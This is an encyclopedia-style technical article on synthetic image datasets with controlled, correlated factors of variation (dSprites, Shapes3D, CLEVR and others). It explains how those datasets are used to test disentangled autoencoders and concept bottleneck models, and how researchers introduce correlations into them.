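# Synthetic image benchmarks with correlated factors for testing concept-based and disentangled models

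## Factors, concepts and the models being tested

Synthetic image benchmarks with correlated factors are sets of computer-generated pictures for testing image models. The program that draws each picture sets a few variables, such as the size and colour of an object, and stores their values with the image. Researchers use these sets to find out whether a neural network represents such properties separately or has merged properties that tend to occur together. This is a question in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Many explanations of a network's output list properties by name, and they are useful only if each name stands for that property alone.

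A model can predict an attribute without seeing the part of the object it describes. Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), the usual test for models that predict attributes first and species second, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with attributes such as bill colour. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher erased the bill from a photograph and ran a trained attribute model on the result. The model still gave high scores to the bill's attributes, including its colour. When they erased the whole head, two of the three bill scores they show stayed high. The training labels don't indicate where in the photograph each attribute is, and a model can predict the bill's attributes from other features of the bird.

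Later measurements across the CUB images agree with the single edited picture. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, masked body parts in these images. Hiding the part that an attribute describes changed a standard model's score for that attribute by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. Newer architectures still have this problem. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested a concept embedding model, a variant that represents each attribute by a vector. Blurring the relevant part lowered the attribute's score by only 0.034, and blurring a random place lowered it by about half as much. Blurring the relevant part also changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so that region affected the network's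 prediction even though the attribute score barely changed.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs and contain the same combinations of features. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) concede in a footnote to *Concept Bottleneck Models* that a skewed validation set can let a model with spurious correlations reach high accuracy on the attributes. They made this problem worse in CUB by giving every training photograph of a species the same attribute labels, chosen by majority vote, so a model can score perfectly by recognising the species, without using the bill at all. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels match the annotators' judgements of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. The models of Koh and colleagues, however, matched the species-wide labels about 97% of the time. Annotators'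 mistakes account for some of that gap, but the rest is hard to explain unless the models infer attributes from the species.

### Factors, correlation and support

A *factor of variation*, or factor, is a variable that an image generator sets when it makes an image. For example, a program that renders a room with one object in it might set the object's size and colour for each picture. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2021) uses these two factors in one of its test sets. A *concept* is a human-readable property that researchers want a model to represent, usually a factor or a yes/no threshold on one, such as "the object is large".

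A *representation* is the list of numbers that a network computes from an image on the way to its output, and each position in the list is a dimension. In a *disentangled* representation, each factor corresponds to one dimension, which encodes no other factor, so enlarging the object changes one number and changing its color changes another. *Entanglement* means that the same dimensions encode two or more factors, as when a single number rises with both size and redness.

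Two factors $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent if the probability of each combination is the product of the separate probabilities, $p(c_1, c_2) = p(c_1)\,p(c_2)$. They are *correlated*, in the broad sense common in this field, if they are not independent. One factor may directly influence the other, or a hidden variable may affect both. For example, foot length and body height both depend on age and sex (Träuble et al.). The *support* of a dataset is the set of combinations with non-zero probability.

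The table gives an example with two sizes and two colours. Its last two columns show the accuracy of a faulty size detector that uses only colour and outputs "large" for every red object.

| Dataset | Large red | Large blue | Small red | Small blue | Correlation coefficient | Accuracy on the same mix | Accuracy on an uncorrelated test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
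| Correlated, full support | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 0.8 | 90% | 50% |
| Correlated, reduced support | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 | 100% | 50% |

An *uncorrelated test set*, in which the factors vary independently, exposes the faulty detector, while a test set with the same mix as the training data overstates its accuracy. Support determines whether training could have corrected the fault. In the 45/5 dataset, one image in ten breaks the rule "red means large", so a learner has some evidence against it. In the 50/0 dataset no image does, so the data give no reason to prefer a true size detector to a colour detector.

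The correlation coefficient in the table is Pearson's, which measures only how well a straight line relates two variables and can miss a dependence entirely. For example, if small and large objects are always red and medium ones are always blue, size completely determines colour. The coefficient is still zero when the three sizes are equally common and equally spaced.

### Autoencoders that learn from images alone

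Most of the models tested are disentanglement methods or concept bottleneck models. In their basic form, disentanglement methods must find the factors from images alone, while concept bottleneck models also receive a label for every concept. *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) treats the two families as closely related and uses the same symbol for true concepts and true factors.

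Most disentanglement methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. It joins two networks. The *encoder* turns an image $x$ into a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over short codes $z$, by giving a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension of the code. The training procedure draws a code from this distribution, and the *decoder* $p(x|z)$ turns the code back into an image. A fixed *prior* $p(z)$ states how codes should be distributed before any image comes in; the usual choice is a standard Gaussian whose dimensions are all independent of one another. Training then maximises, summed over the images,

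$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder assigns a high probability to the original image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image is from the prior. Subtracting it pulls the codes towards the prior and limits how much information each code can carry. After training, researchers usually drop the random draw and use the encoder's mean as the representation.

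As Träuble and colleagues point out, this objective does not assign a meaning to any individual dimension, so later variants encourage different dimensions to capture different factors. The β-VAE multiplies the divergence by an adjustable constant β, while FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between the dimensions of the code. The hope is that independent dimensions will correspond to independent factors, which is reasonable when the factors in a dataset vary independently but doubtful otherwise.

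*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2019) proved that learning disentangled representations from images alone is impossible without further assumptions, even when the factors are independent. The theorem covers codes with at least two dimensions whose density is a product of one density per dimension. For any such code, infinitely many invertible functions mix every dimension into every other yet leave the overall distribution of codes unchanged.

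For example, let $s$ and $k$ be independent standard Gaussians that encode size and colour. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives $(s+k)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s-k)/\sqrt{2}$, which are also independent standard Gaussians, but each depends on both size and colour. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images with the same frequencies. The images alone therefore give no basis for choosing the separated code over the mixed one. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones. It does not cover codes with dependent dimensions, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for them.

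The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary data, but a method can still succeed if its *inductive biases*, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, suit the way the images were generated. To test existing methods, the same researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and settings such as the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without the true factor values. Extra information during training can also make disentanglement possible. Träuble and colleagues describe work from 2020 in which pairs of images that differed in a known number of factors, without any indication of which ones, were enough for disentanglement when the factors were independent.

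### Models with a layer of named concepts

In a *concept bottleneck model* (CBM), concept labels specify what each dimension should represent. Koh and colleagues write the model as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The concept predictor $g$ maps an image $x$ to predicted concepts $\hat{c}$, usually one number per concept, and the label predictor $f$ maps those numbers to a predicted label $\hat{y}$. For the rendered room, the concepts might be "large" and "red", and the label might be whether the object is both; $f$ would receive only those two numbers. Koh and colleagues' models predicted a bird's species from 112 attributes and a grade of arthritis from ten clinical readings of a knee X-ray.

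They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- *Independent training* fits $g$ to the true concepts and, separately, fits $f$ to the true concepts and labels. In use, $f$ then receives predicted concepts, errors included, although it learned from correct ones.
- *Sequential training* fits $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the outputs of $g$, which removes this mismatch.
- *Joint training* fits both at once by minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g_j(x), c_j)$, where $L_Y$ is the error on the label, $L_{C_j}$ the error on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ the weight on the concepts.

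As $\lambda$ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary network training, in which the middle layer need not match the concepts. As $\lambda$ approaches infinity, it becomes sequential training. On birds, the species error was 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training, 19.9% for joint training and 17.5% for a standard network trained without concept labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) states that independent training gives the closest match between concepts and their human meaning, with some loss of performance. In the bird results, independent training has lower accuracy than joint training but not than sequential training. Joint training is more accurate because it lets the label error change the concepts, which also means they may not keep their human meaning.

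The values that $g$ passes to $f$ can be *hard* (0 or 1), *soft* (probabilities between 0 and 1) or *logits* (the unbounded scores that the network converts into probabilities). Papers apply these terms to models differently. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hard CBM" for independently trained models and "soft" and "logit" for jointly trained ones. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) classifies models by what $f$ receives at test time, regardless of how they were trained.

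The form in which a CBM passes on its concept predictions has effects that accuracy does not measure. Soft values of 0.7 and 0.9 for the concept "large" both mean that the object is large, but the difference between them can carry information about something else, a problem called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two CBMs on toy data with three independent concepts. The models were identical except that one passed on probabilities and the other logits. They had almost the same concept and label accuracy, but the correlations among their predicted concepts differed markedly.

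A CBM also allows *intervention*, in which a person replaces a predicted concept with a corrected value before the model predicts the label. If $g$ outputs "small" for a large red object, a person can set the value to "large" and have $f$ recompute the label. With hard or soft values, the person enters 0 or 1. Logits have no such natural values, so Koh and colleagues used the 5th or 95th percentile of the concept's logits on the training images. In either case, the intervention changes a number inside the model and does not show what would happen if someone altered the object itself.

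A *concept direction*, also called a concept activation vector, is a direction in a trained network's activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. They usually find it by fitting a linear classifier that separates the network's activations on images with the concept from those on images without it.

### What known factors make possible

To test any of these models, the tester needs to know what each image contains, and a generator provides this information exactly. For example, the stored size of an object is its true size, not an annotator's estimate. The tester can therefore compare every dimension of a representation with every factor.

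The tester can also change one factor alone. Rendering the same room twice, with only the object made larger, shows which numbers in the representation change with size. Removing an object is just as easy. Removing one from a photograph usually means editing by hand, which is why Heidemann and colleagues could offer only examples for birds but ran removal tests over whole test sets of generated scenes.

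The correlated benchmarks also let researchers control how the factors co-occur. A researcher can train a model on the 45/5 mix in the table and test it on equal shares of all four combinations. Real collections often lack the images for such a test. In a set of German traffic signs, for example, Heidemann and colleagues could compare only 18 of 903 pairs of concepts, because the other pairs had too few images to separate the two concepts.

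The same control lets researchers rule out correlation as the cause of a failure. Raman and colleagues drew pictures of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position carried no information about the shape at any other. Every network they trained for 50 passes through the data predicted the concepts perfectly, but changing pixels outside the relevant position could still shift a concept's score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. These worst-case changes had no size limit and may resemble nothing in the training data. A milder test, using the version with eight shapes, compared actual pictures that shared one concept and differed in the rest. The largest disagreement in a concept's score, averaged over concepts, dropped to 0.06 once the training set contained half of the available concept combinations. So on ordinary pictures, the range of combinations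 in the training set had a large effect even though no two positions were correlated.

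## How the images and their labels are generated

One program produces both the images and their labels, in five steps. The researcher chooses the factors and the values each can take, and then a distribution over combinations of values. The program draws a combination and renders an image of it. It then computes the concepts from the factor values, and a class label from the concepts. With $v$ for the list of factor values,

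$$v \sim p(v), \qquad x = R(v, \varepsilon), \qquad c = a(v), \qquad y = h(c),$$

where $R$ is the renderer, $\varepsilon$ is any randomness that the factors do not cover, such as background noise, and $a$ and $h$ are rules that the researcher writes. An autoencoder trains on $x$ alone, while a concept bottleneck model also needs $c$ and $y$.

The concept labels come from $v$, not the image, so a label can be correct even when the concept is impossible to see in the image. This happens in dSprites, one of the most widely used datasets of this kind.

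### Complete grids of factor values

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 64 by 64 pixel images of a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. The images vary in shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. Every combination appears exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images.

A grid like this makes the factors independent without any sampling. If one factor has $n_1$ values and another has $n_2$, each pair of values appears in $1/(n_1 n_2)$ of the images, which is the product of the individual values' shares, $1/n_1$ and $1/n_2$. To correlate the factors, researchers have to leave some images out or draw some more often than others.

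*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), usually called Shapes3D, is a second complete grid. Each image shows a sphere, cube, cylinder or capsule in a room, and the colours of the floor, wall and object vary separately. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists the dataset's 15 orientations as angles from −30 to 30 degrees.

Researchers borrowed Cars3D and SmallNORB from other fields. Cars3D comes from *Deep Visual Analogy-Making* (Reed, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which trained a network on renderings of 3D car models to rotate one car by analogy with another. SmallNORB consists of photographs of 50 toys, which Huang and LeCun (*THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0*, 2005) took with two cameras, changing the viewing angle and the lighting in fixed steps. MPI3D, from *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), has both simulated and photographed versions, for testing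 transfer to real images. The photographs show a robot arm holding simple objects.

| Dataset | Images | Factors (number of values) |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 | shape (3), size (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) |
| Shapes3D | 480,000 | floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), shape (4), orientation (15) |
| Cars3D | 17,568 | car model (183), rotation (24), camera elevation (4) |
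| SmallNORB | 48,600 | category (5), individual toy (10), camera elevation (9), rotation (18), lighting (6) |
| MPI3D, photographs | 1,036,800 | object colour (6), shape (6), size (2), height (3), background colour (3), two arm positions (40 each) |

In each row, the value counts multiply to the number of images (counting one image from each camera pair for SmallNORB). This check is useful for Cars3D because published descriptions of it disagree. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) gives 199 car models. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, give 183 but add a fourth factor, "height", with three values. Cars3D has 17,568 images, and only 183 × 24 × 4, with no height factor, gives that total.

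*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) lists category, elevation, rotation and lighting as the four factors of SmallNORB. It leaves out the individual toy, so each of the 4,860 combinations of those factors has ten different pictures. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) counts SmallNORB among the datasets in which the factors fully determine the image, but this is true only if the toy is one of the factors. An autoencoder must encode which toy is in the picture to reconstruct it, and a tester using the four-factor list has no label to match that information to. *A Sober Look* also introduces three versions of dSprites with deliberate randomness, which give the shape a random colour, put noise behind it, or place it on a random patch of Munch's *The Scream*.

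A complete grid contains few images once a researcher fixes most of the factors. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, count only 80 images in Shapes3D where only object colour and size vary, and 240 in dSprites where only size and orientation vary. Both sets are too small to train a network on, and using any distribution other than the uniform one means discarding still more images. Their generator, FactoShapes, samples colour, size and position from continuous ranges, and they used it to make 100,000 images in which only colour and size vary. They also restricted the positions so that even the largest object stays inside the frame. Otherwise the frame would cut off large objects near the edge, and the image would no longer show size and position separately.

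Even independent factors can differ in how strongly they affect the pixels. In FactoShapes, changing the hue alters every pixel of the object, so the squared change in the image grows with the object's area, as $s^2$ for size $s$. Changing the size alters only a band along the outline, so the squared change grows with the perimeter, as $s$. The square roots of these, which measure the size of each effect, grow as $s$ and $\sqrt{s}$. The largest object Gupta and colleagues used is twice the size of the smallest, so the ratio of the hue effect to the size effect grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, across their range.

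This probably affects what an autoencoder learns, since its reconstruction term depends on pixels. Reed and colleagues suspected a similar effect in a set of video-game characters. The colour of a character's arm hardly changes the image, so a network that predicts pixels gets only a weak signal about it, while a classifier trained on the attribute gets a strong one.

### One image from its factors to its class

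Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turned dSprites into a classification task with five concepts and eight classes. They numbered each factor's values from zero and set each concept to 1 if its factor's number is below a threshold. The table applies this rule to one image of a heart, using the factor values in the example notebook for Google's *dSprites* (2017).

| Factor | Value | Number | Threshold | Concept |
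|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | heart | 2 (of 0–2) | below 2 | $c_1 = 0$ |
| Size | 0.9 | 4 (of 0–5) | below 3 | $c_2 = 0$ |
| Orientation | 92.3° | 10 (of 0–39) | below 20 | $c_3 = 1$ |
| Horizontal position | 0.19 | 6 (of 0–31) | below 16 | $c_4 = 1$ |
| Vertical position | 0.77 | 24 (of 0–31) | below 16 | $c_5 = 0$ |

The images are in a fixed order in which vertical position changes fastest, so the numbers also give the image's index in the file. Counting from zero, that index is 2 × 245,760 + 4 × 40,960 + 10 × 1,024 + 6 × 32 + 24 = 665,816.

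The label rule is

$$y = \begin{cases} 2c_2 + c_4 & \text{if } c_1 = 1 \text{ (square or ellipse)},\\ 4 + 2c_3 + c_5 & \text{if } c_1 = 0 \text{ (heart)}.\end{cases}$$

For the heart this gives 4 + 2 × 1 + 0 = 6. An ellipse with the same size, orientation and position would have $c_1 = 1$ and belong to class 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. Moving the heart to the right-hand half of the range changes $c_4$ but leaves it in class 6, because the rule does not use horizontal position for hearts. Hearts make up a third of the full grid, so classes 4 to 7 each contain a twelfth of the images, and classes 0 to 3 each contain a sixth.

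Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used only part of the grid. For the version with independent factors, they kept every second value of each factor except shape. That should leave 3 × 3 × 20 × 16 × 16 = 46,080 images, but they report about 32,000, which would match a 70% training split. They built a similar task on Shapes3D, with one concept for each of the six factors.

### What the choice of concepts decides

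A threshold suits an ordered factor such as size, where "below 3" means "small". Shape is categorical and has no order, so "below 2" groups squares with ellipses only because the heart comes last in the numbering. Tonnaer classes orientation in dSprites and the three hues in Shapes3D as cyclic. A threshold splits a cyclic factor in two places, both at the chosen value and where the last value meets the first. An object just short of a full turn therefore gets the opposite concept label from one just past zero, though the two look almost the same. In the Shapes3D task, the floor concept is true for the first five of the ten hues, a half of the colour wheel that people have no name for.

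Researchers can also define several concepts on one factor, such as "square", "ellipse" and "heart" as separate yes/no questions. These concepts are correlated even when the factors are independent. Each is true in a third of the images and no two are true together, so the covariance of any two is $0 - \tfrac{1}{9}$ and the variance of each is $\tfrac{2}{9}$. The correlation coefficient is therefore −0.5, and for $k$ equally common values it is $-1/(k-1)$. A tester who treats every correlation between predicted concepts as entanglement will therefore wrongly fault a model for lowering its "heart" score when the image shows a square. With one concept per factor, as in the dSprites task, the true concepts are independent on the full grid.

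Some factors have no corresponding concept. Camposampiero and colleagues separate the factors that a task needs from the rest. In one of their examples, the label covers the size, shape and colour of the object in Shapes3D but not the colours of the floor and wall, which fill most of the picture. If the floor's colour is correlated with the object's size, a network can use it to predict size, and the model has no floor concept that would reveal this.

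In the dSprites task, the concepts are enough to determine the label, because each of the 32 possible combinations of concepts belongs to one of eight classes, with four combinations per class. If squares and ellipses belonged to different classes, the concepts would not be enough, because no concept separates the two shapes. A concept bottleneck model could then classify both correctly only by encoding the difference in some other way, for example by setting $c_1$ to 0.8 for squares and 0.95 for ellipses. Training for accuracy would reward this, which is a form of leakage. The actual task creates less incentive for leakage, because the correct concepts already give the right class.

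### Orientations that the picture does not show

As Gupta and colleagues point out for dSprites, a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. The concept $c_3$, which is true for the first half of the orientations, is therefore nearly impossible to detect in images of these two of the three shapes. Of the four orientations at which a square looks the same, two lie in the first half of the circle and two in the second. If the images matched exactly, no model could predict $c_3$ better than chance for squares and ellipses, and the best possible accuracy over the whole grid would be about two thirds.

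The pictures do not quite match because of how Matthey and colleagues spaced the angles. The 40 orientations run from 0 to 360 degrees in 39 equal steps of 9.23 degrees, so a half turn is 19.5 steps, and an ellipse turned by 20 steps looks tilted 4.6 degrees from where it started. When the ellipses are sorted by visible tilt, $c_3$ alternates between 1 and 0 every 4.6 degrees. A network with enough capacity could score well on the concept by learning this pattern, which comes from the spacing of the grid and has little to do with "turned by less than half".

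The first and last orientations are also the same rotation, although Matthey and colleagues meant every picture to have different pixels. On the full grid, two identical pictures therefore get different labels, with $c_3$ equal to 1 for one and 0 for the other. The thinned version of the task avoids this contradiction because it keeps only every second orientation, which removes one of the two.

The label rule of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues uses orientation only for hearts, the one shape without such a symmetry, so the class can be determined from the image even when $c_3$ cannot. Low accuracy on $c_3$ is still hard to interpret, because it may be due to the images as much as the model. Camposampiero and colleagues left orientation out of their dSprites task because it is ambiguous. Autoencoders may also have trouble with orientation. Gupta and colleagues trained a β-VAE on all of dSprites,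 then examined it on images that varied only in size and orientation. Only one dimension of the code was active, and it encoded size. They did not test whether the symmetries caused this.

### Several objects or parts in one picture

In all of these grids, each picture has one object, so "the colour of the object" has a single answer. CLEVR, a 2017 dataset designed for questions about scenes, puts between three and ten objects in each picture. Each object has one of three shapes, two materials, eight colours and, in the original release, two sizes (Camposampiero and colleagues list three). With two sizes, there are 96 kinds of object. Three objects already allow 96³ = 884,736 choices, before counting their positions, so a generator has to sample combinations instead of listing them all.

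Concepts for these scenes have to describe either the whole picture, such as "there is a red object", or a particular object. Whole-picture concepts can be correlated even if every object gets its colour and shape independently. For example, "there is a red object" and "there is a cube" are independent among pictures with the same number of objects, but when the number varies, pictures with more objects are more likely to contain both. If every count from three to ten is equally common, the correlation coefficient is about 0.08, which is weak but can't be detected from the factors of individual objects.

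FunnyBirds, from 2023, assembles cartoon birds from interchangeable beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails. Each species is a fixed choice of parts, so parts are correlated within the dataset, as attributes are in real bird species. But the program can also render the same bird without its beak, or with another bird's beak. Elements, from 2024, scatters several small shapes over each image, each with its own colour and texture. Researchers choose which combinations occur and which of them define a class. They use the dataset mainly to study concept directions.

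### Which datasets researchers still use

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D, MPI3D, CLEVR and a set of abstract puzzle images. Almost every model was perfectly accurate when the training data included all the combinations in the test. Accuracy mostly dropped as the test combinations became less similar to those in training, and no model performed well on factor values absent from training. The images are therefore easy for current networks, but the datasets remain useful because researchers can choose which combinations to withhold.

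*Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li, 2026) used Shapes3D and Cars3D to measure disentanglement in a new image generator. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 0.999 out of 1 on Shapes3D by one standard score, so that score can barely separate good methods on this dataset. On Cars3D, no method got above 0.36 by a stricter score. In August 2026, Gupta and colleagues used dSprites alongside the generator they had built to get around dSprites' limits. None of these three studies used SmallNORB.

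## How correlations are introduced and controlled

With a complete grid such as dSprites or Shapes3D, researchers can correlate factors only by resampling or removing images. With a renderer such as CLEVR's, they can generate as many images of each combination of factor values as they want. Researchers use several methods to introduce correlations, and each has side effects on the rest of the dataset.

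### Two balanced concepts

Suppose two yes/no concepts each hold in half of the images and have a Pearson correlation of $r$. Then both hold in $(1+r)/4$ of the images, neither holds in $(1+r)/4$, and each holds alone in $(1-r)/4$. The images where exactly one concept holds therefore make up $(1-r)/2$ of the dataset.

Heidemann and colleagues looked closely at one such pair, a ring (torus) and a faceted ball (icosphere), with a coefficient of 0.89. At that value, 5.5% of images contain only one of the two shapes. In their full datasets of 10,000 images, that is 550 images, about half with only a ring and half with only a ball.

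A model could recognise rings perfectly, ignore balls, and give the ring's score for both concepts. On test images with the same correlation, it would be right about the ball 94.5% of the time, because that is how often an image contains both shapes or neither. On an uncorrelated test set, its accuracy on the ball would be 50%, the same as the size detector's when it used only colour. A model that had learned to recognise the ball could beat this shortcut by at most 5.5 percentage points on the correlated test set, a gap that is easy to mistake for ordinary error.

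### Resampling along a diagonal

Träuble and colleagues correlated two ordered factors by giving each pair of values the probability

$$p(c_1, c_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(c_1 - a c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad a = \frac{c_1^{\max}}{c_2^{\max}}.$$

Pairs of factor values on the line $c_1 = a c_2$ are the most likely, and the probability falls with distance from the line. The strength parameter σ is the width of the band of likely pairs as a fraction of the factors' range, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. Träuble and colleagues used σ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and an infinite σ for independent factors. They drew the remaining factors uniformly.

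They print $a$ upside down, presumably by mistake. Size in Shapes3D runs from 0 to 7 and orientation from 0 to 14, so their ratio would be 2, and the line would reach the largest size only a quarter of the way through the orientations. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, give the ratio shown above, which takes the line from corner to corner. They also describe how to draw the images:

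1. Draw a batch three to six times larger than needed, uniformly from the full dataset.
2. Compute each image's weight from the formula.
3. Draw the final batch from the large one, with replacement, in proportion to the weights.

For size and orientation in Shapes3D, σ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 give correlation coefficients of about 0.81, 0.45 and 0.19. The sampling method also makes middle values more common than extreme ones, because middle values have neighbours on both sides of the line and extreme values have them on only one. At σ = 0.2, each of the two middle sizes appears in about 15% of images and the smallest and largest in under 9% each, compared with 12.5% for every size in the full grid.

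The formula also assumes that factors are ordered, but hues are cyclic. Träuble and colleagues correlated object colour with size by numbering the hues, so the formula pairs the first hue with the smallest objects and the last hue with the largest, even though the two hues are neighbours on the colour wheel.

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) extended the recipe in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*. They replaced $c_2$ (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) with $1 - c_2$ to reverse a correlation, and multiplied the formulas for individual pairs to correlate up to three pairs at once. In their hardest setting, one factor, such as shape, is correlated with all the others. This also correlates the others with one another. For example, floor colour and wall colour tend to go together because both tend to go with shape.

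### Thresholding Gaussian variables

To correlate yes/no concepts, a researcher can draw Gaussian variables with a chosen covariance and set each concept to 1 if its variable is positive. Two such variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. For balanced concepts the correlation coefficient is twice the probability of agreement minus one, so

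$$r = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho).$$

Thresholding weakens the correlation. A latent correlation of 0.7 produces a correlation of about 0.49 between the concepts, and producing a correlation of 0.89 between the concepts requires a latent correlation of about 0.985.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used this recipe for a small dataset without images. Three Gaussian variables have unit variance and covariance δ with one another, and nonlinear functions turn them into the seven numbers that the model receives. Each concept is whether one of the variables is positive, and the label is 1 if at least two of them are. Each concept is true in half of the samples at every δ, and by symmetry the label is 1 in half of them too. But raising δ both correlates the concepts and makes each one match the label more often, from 75% of samples at δ = 0 to about 87% at δ = 0.7. If a model behaves worse at δ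 = 0.7, the cause could be either the correlation between concepts or the closer match between each concept and the label.

Leemann and colleagues weighted every combination of factors in Shapes3D by a Gaussian density centred on the middle of the grid, without any thresholds, which let them correlate many factors at once. Even at ρ = 0, the extreme hues appear only about a fifth as often as the middle ones, so the fair baseline is the ρ = 0 version, not the original dataset. The covariance matrix must also be valid, which limits how many strong correlations can coexist. When adding correlated pairs, they started from ρ = 0.7 and repeatedly multiplied it by 0.9 until the matrix's smallest eigenvalue was at least 0.2. A setting with more correlated pairs may therefore have a weaker correlation in each pair.

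### Restricting one factor by another

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues correlated the factors of dSprites by limiting which values can occur together. Their strength parameter λ, from 0 to 4, is the number of links in a chain of restrictions. At λ = 1, each shape appears in only a random half of the six sizes. At λ = 2, the size also restricts the orientation. The third link restricts the horizontal position, and the fourth restricts the vertical position.

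The draw favours some values over others. For squares and ellipses, it takes three sizes from the four smallest. For other shapes it is meant to favour larger sizes, but a quarter of six rounds down to one, so the formula as printed lets hearts have any three of the six. On average, 75% of the squares and ellipses and 50% of the hearts are then small (one of the three smallest sizes), which gives a coefficient of about 0.25 between the concepts "not a heart" and "small". In individual draws, the coefficient can fall to −0.38 if hearts get the three smallest sizes and reach 1 if they get the three largest. Two datasets with the same λ may therefore have correlations of opposite sign, and anyone comparing them needs to know the random seed.

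Each link halves the number of available images. To offset this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues apply the thinning described earlier only to the factors that the chain has not yet reached, which gives every version about the same number of images. The versions still differ in their factor values, with 16 vertical positions at λ = 0 and all 32 at λ = 4. Only three of the six sizes remain at λ = 0, so the concept "small" can't be balanced even when the factors are independent.

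### Controlling which objects share a scene

In scenes with several objects, two concepts can be correlated because the objects appear together. Heidemann and colleagues used the CLEVR generator to render scenes of two to four objects with six possible shapes, choosing size, material and colour at random. They varied how often two of the shapes appeared together, with correlation coefficients from 0 to 1. Because the generator is partly random, the actual coefficients were values such as 0.89 instead of round numbers.

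The datasets were designed to be balanced, with no correlation between the other shapes. The limit on the number of objects makes this hard to achieve exactly. If every shape occurs at most once per scene and in half of all scenes, a scene with a cube has less room for a cone. If scenes with two, three and four objects are also equally common, the average correlation between shapes is −0.11. Allowing repeated shapes would ease the constraint. The effect is small, but a tester who expects exactly zero could attribute it to the model.

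### Tying the background to the class

A correlation can also involve a feature that no concept describes. In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took a random 75% of the dSprites training images and set each image's background brightness to 0.1 times its class number, from 0 for class 0 to 0.7 for class 7.

If the remaining quarter keep their black background, a model could classify nearly 80% of the training images correctly from the background alone. A model could also infer concepts from the background. Classes 4 to 7 contain only hearts, so a background brightness of 0.4 or more means that the shape is a heart.

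The images outside the 75% all have a black background, so each class appears only on black or on its own shade. Only 15 of the 64 combinations of class and brightness occur.

Waterbirds, a set of bird images, similarly correlates bird type with surroundings in its training data. According to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), its 5,794 test images lack this correlation, which penalises models that rely on the surroundings.

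### Withholding combinations

Camposampiero and colleagues held out chosen combinations of factor values from training and tested on them. Their parameter $c$ sets the smallest number of values that a test image may share with its closest training image, counting only the factors the task uses. Suppose the task uses size, shape and object colour, and the researcher marks a range of values of each factor as restricted. With $c = 2$, training excludes only the images in which all three values are restricted, and with $c = 1$, it excludes every image in which at least two are.

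For a given $c$, the algorithm checks every set of $c + 1$ factors and removes images whose values for all of those factors fall in the restricted ranges. At $c = 0$, the test set contains values that never occurred in training. When $c$ equals the number of factors, training covers every test combination. Camposampiero and colleagues set the ranges to exclude about 60% of attribute pairs and report that the number of training images and the number of training combinations stayed fixed as $c$ varied.

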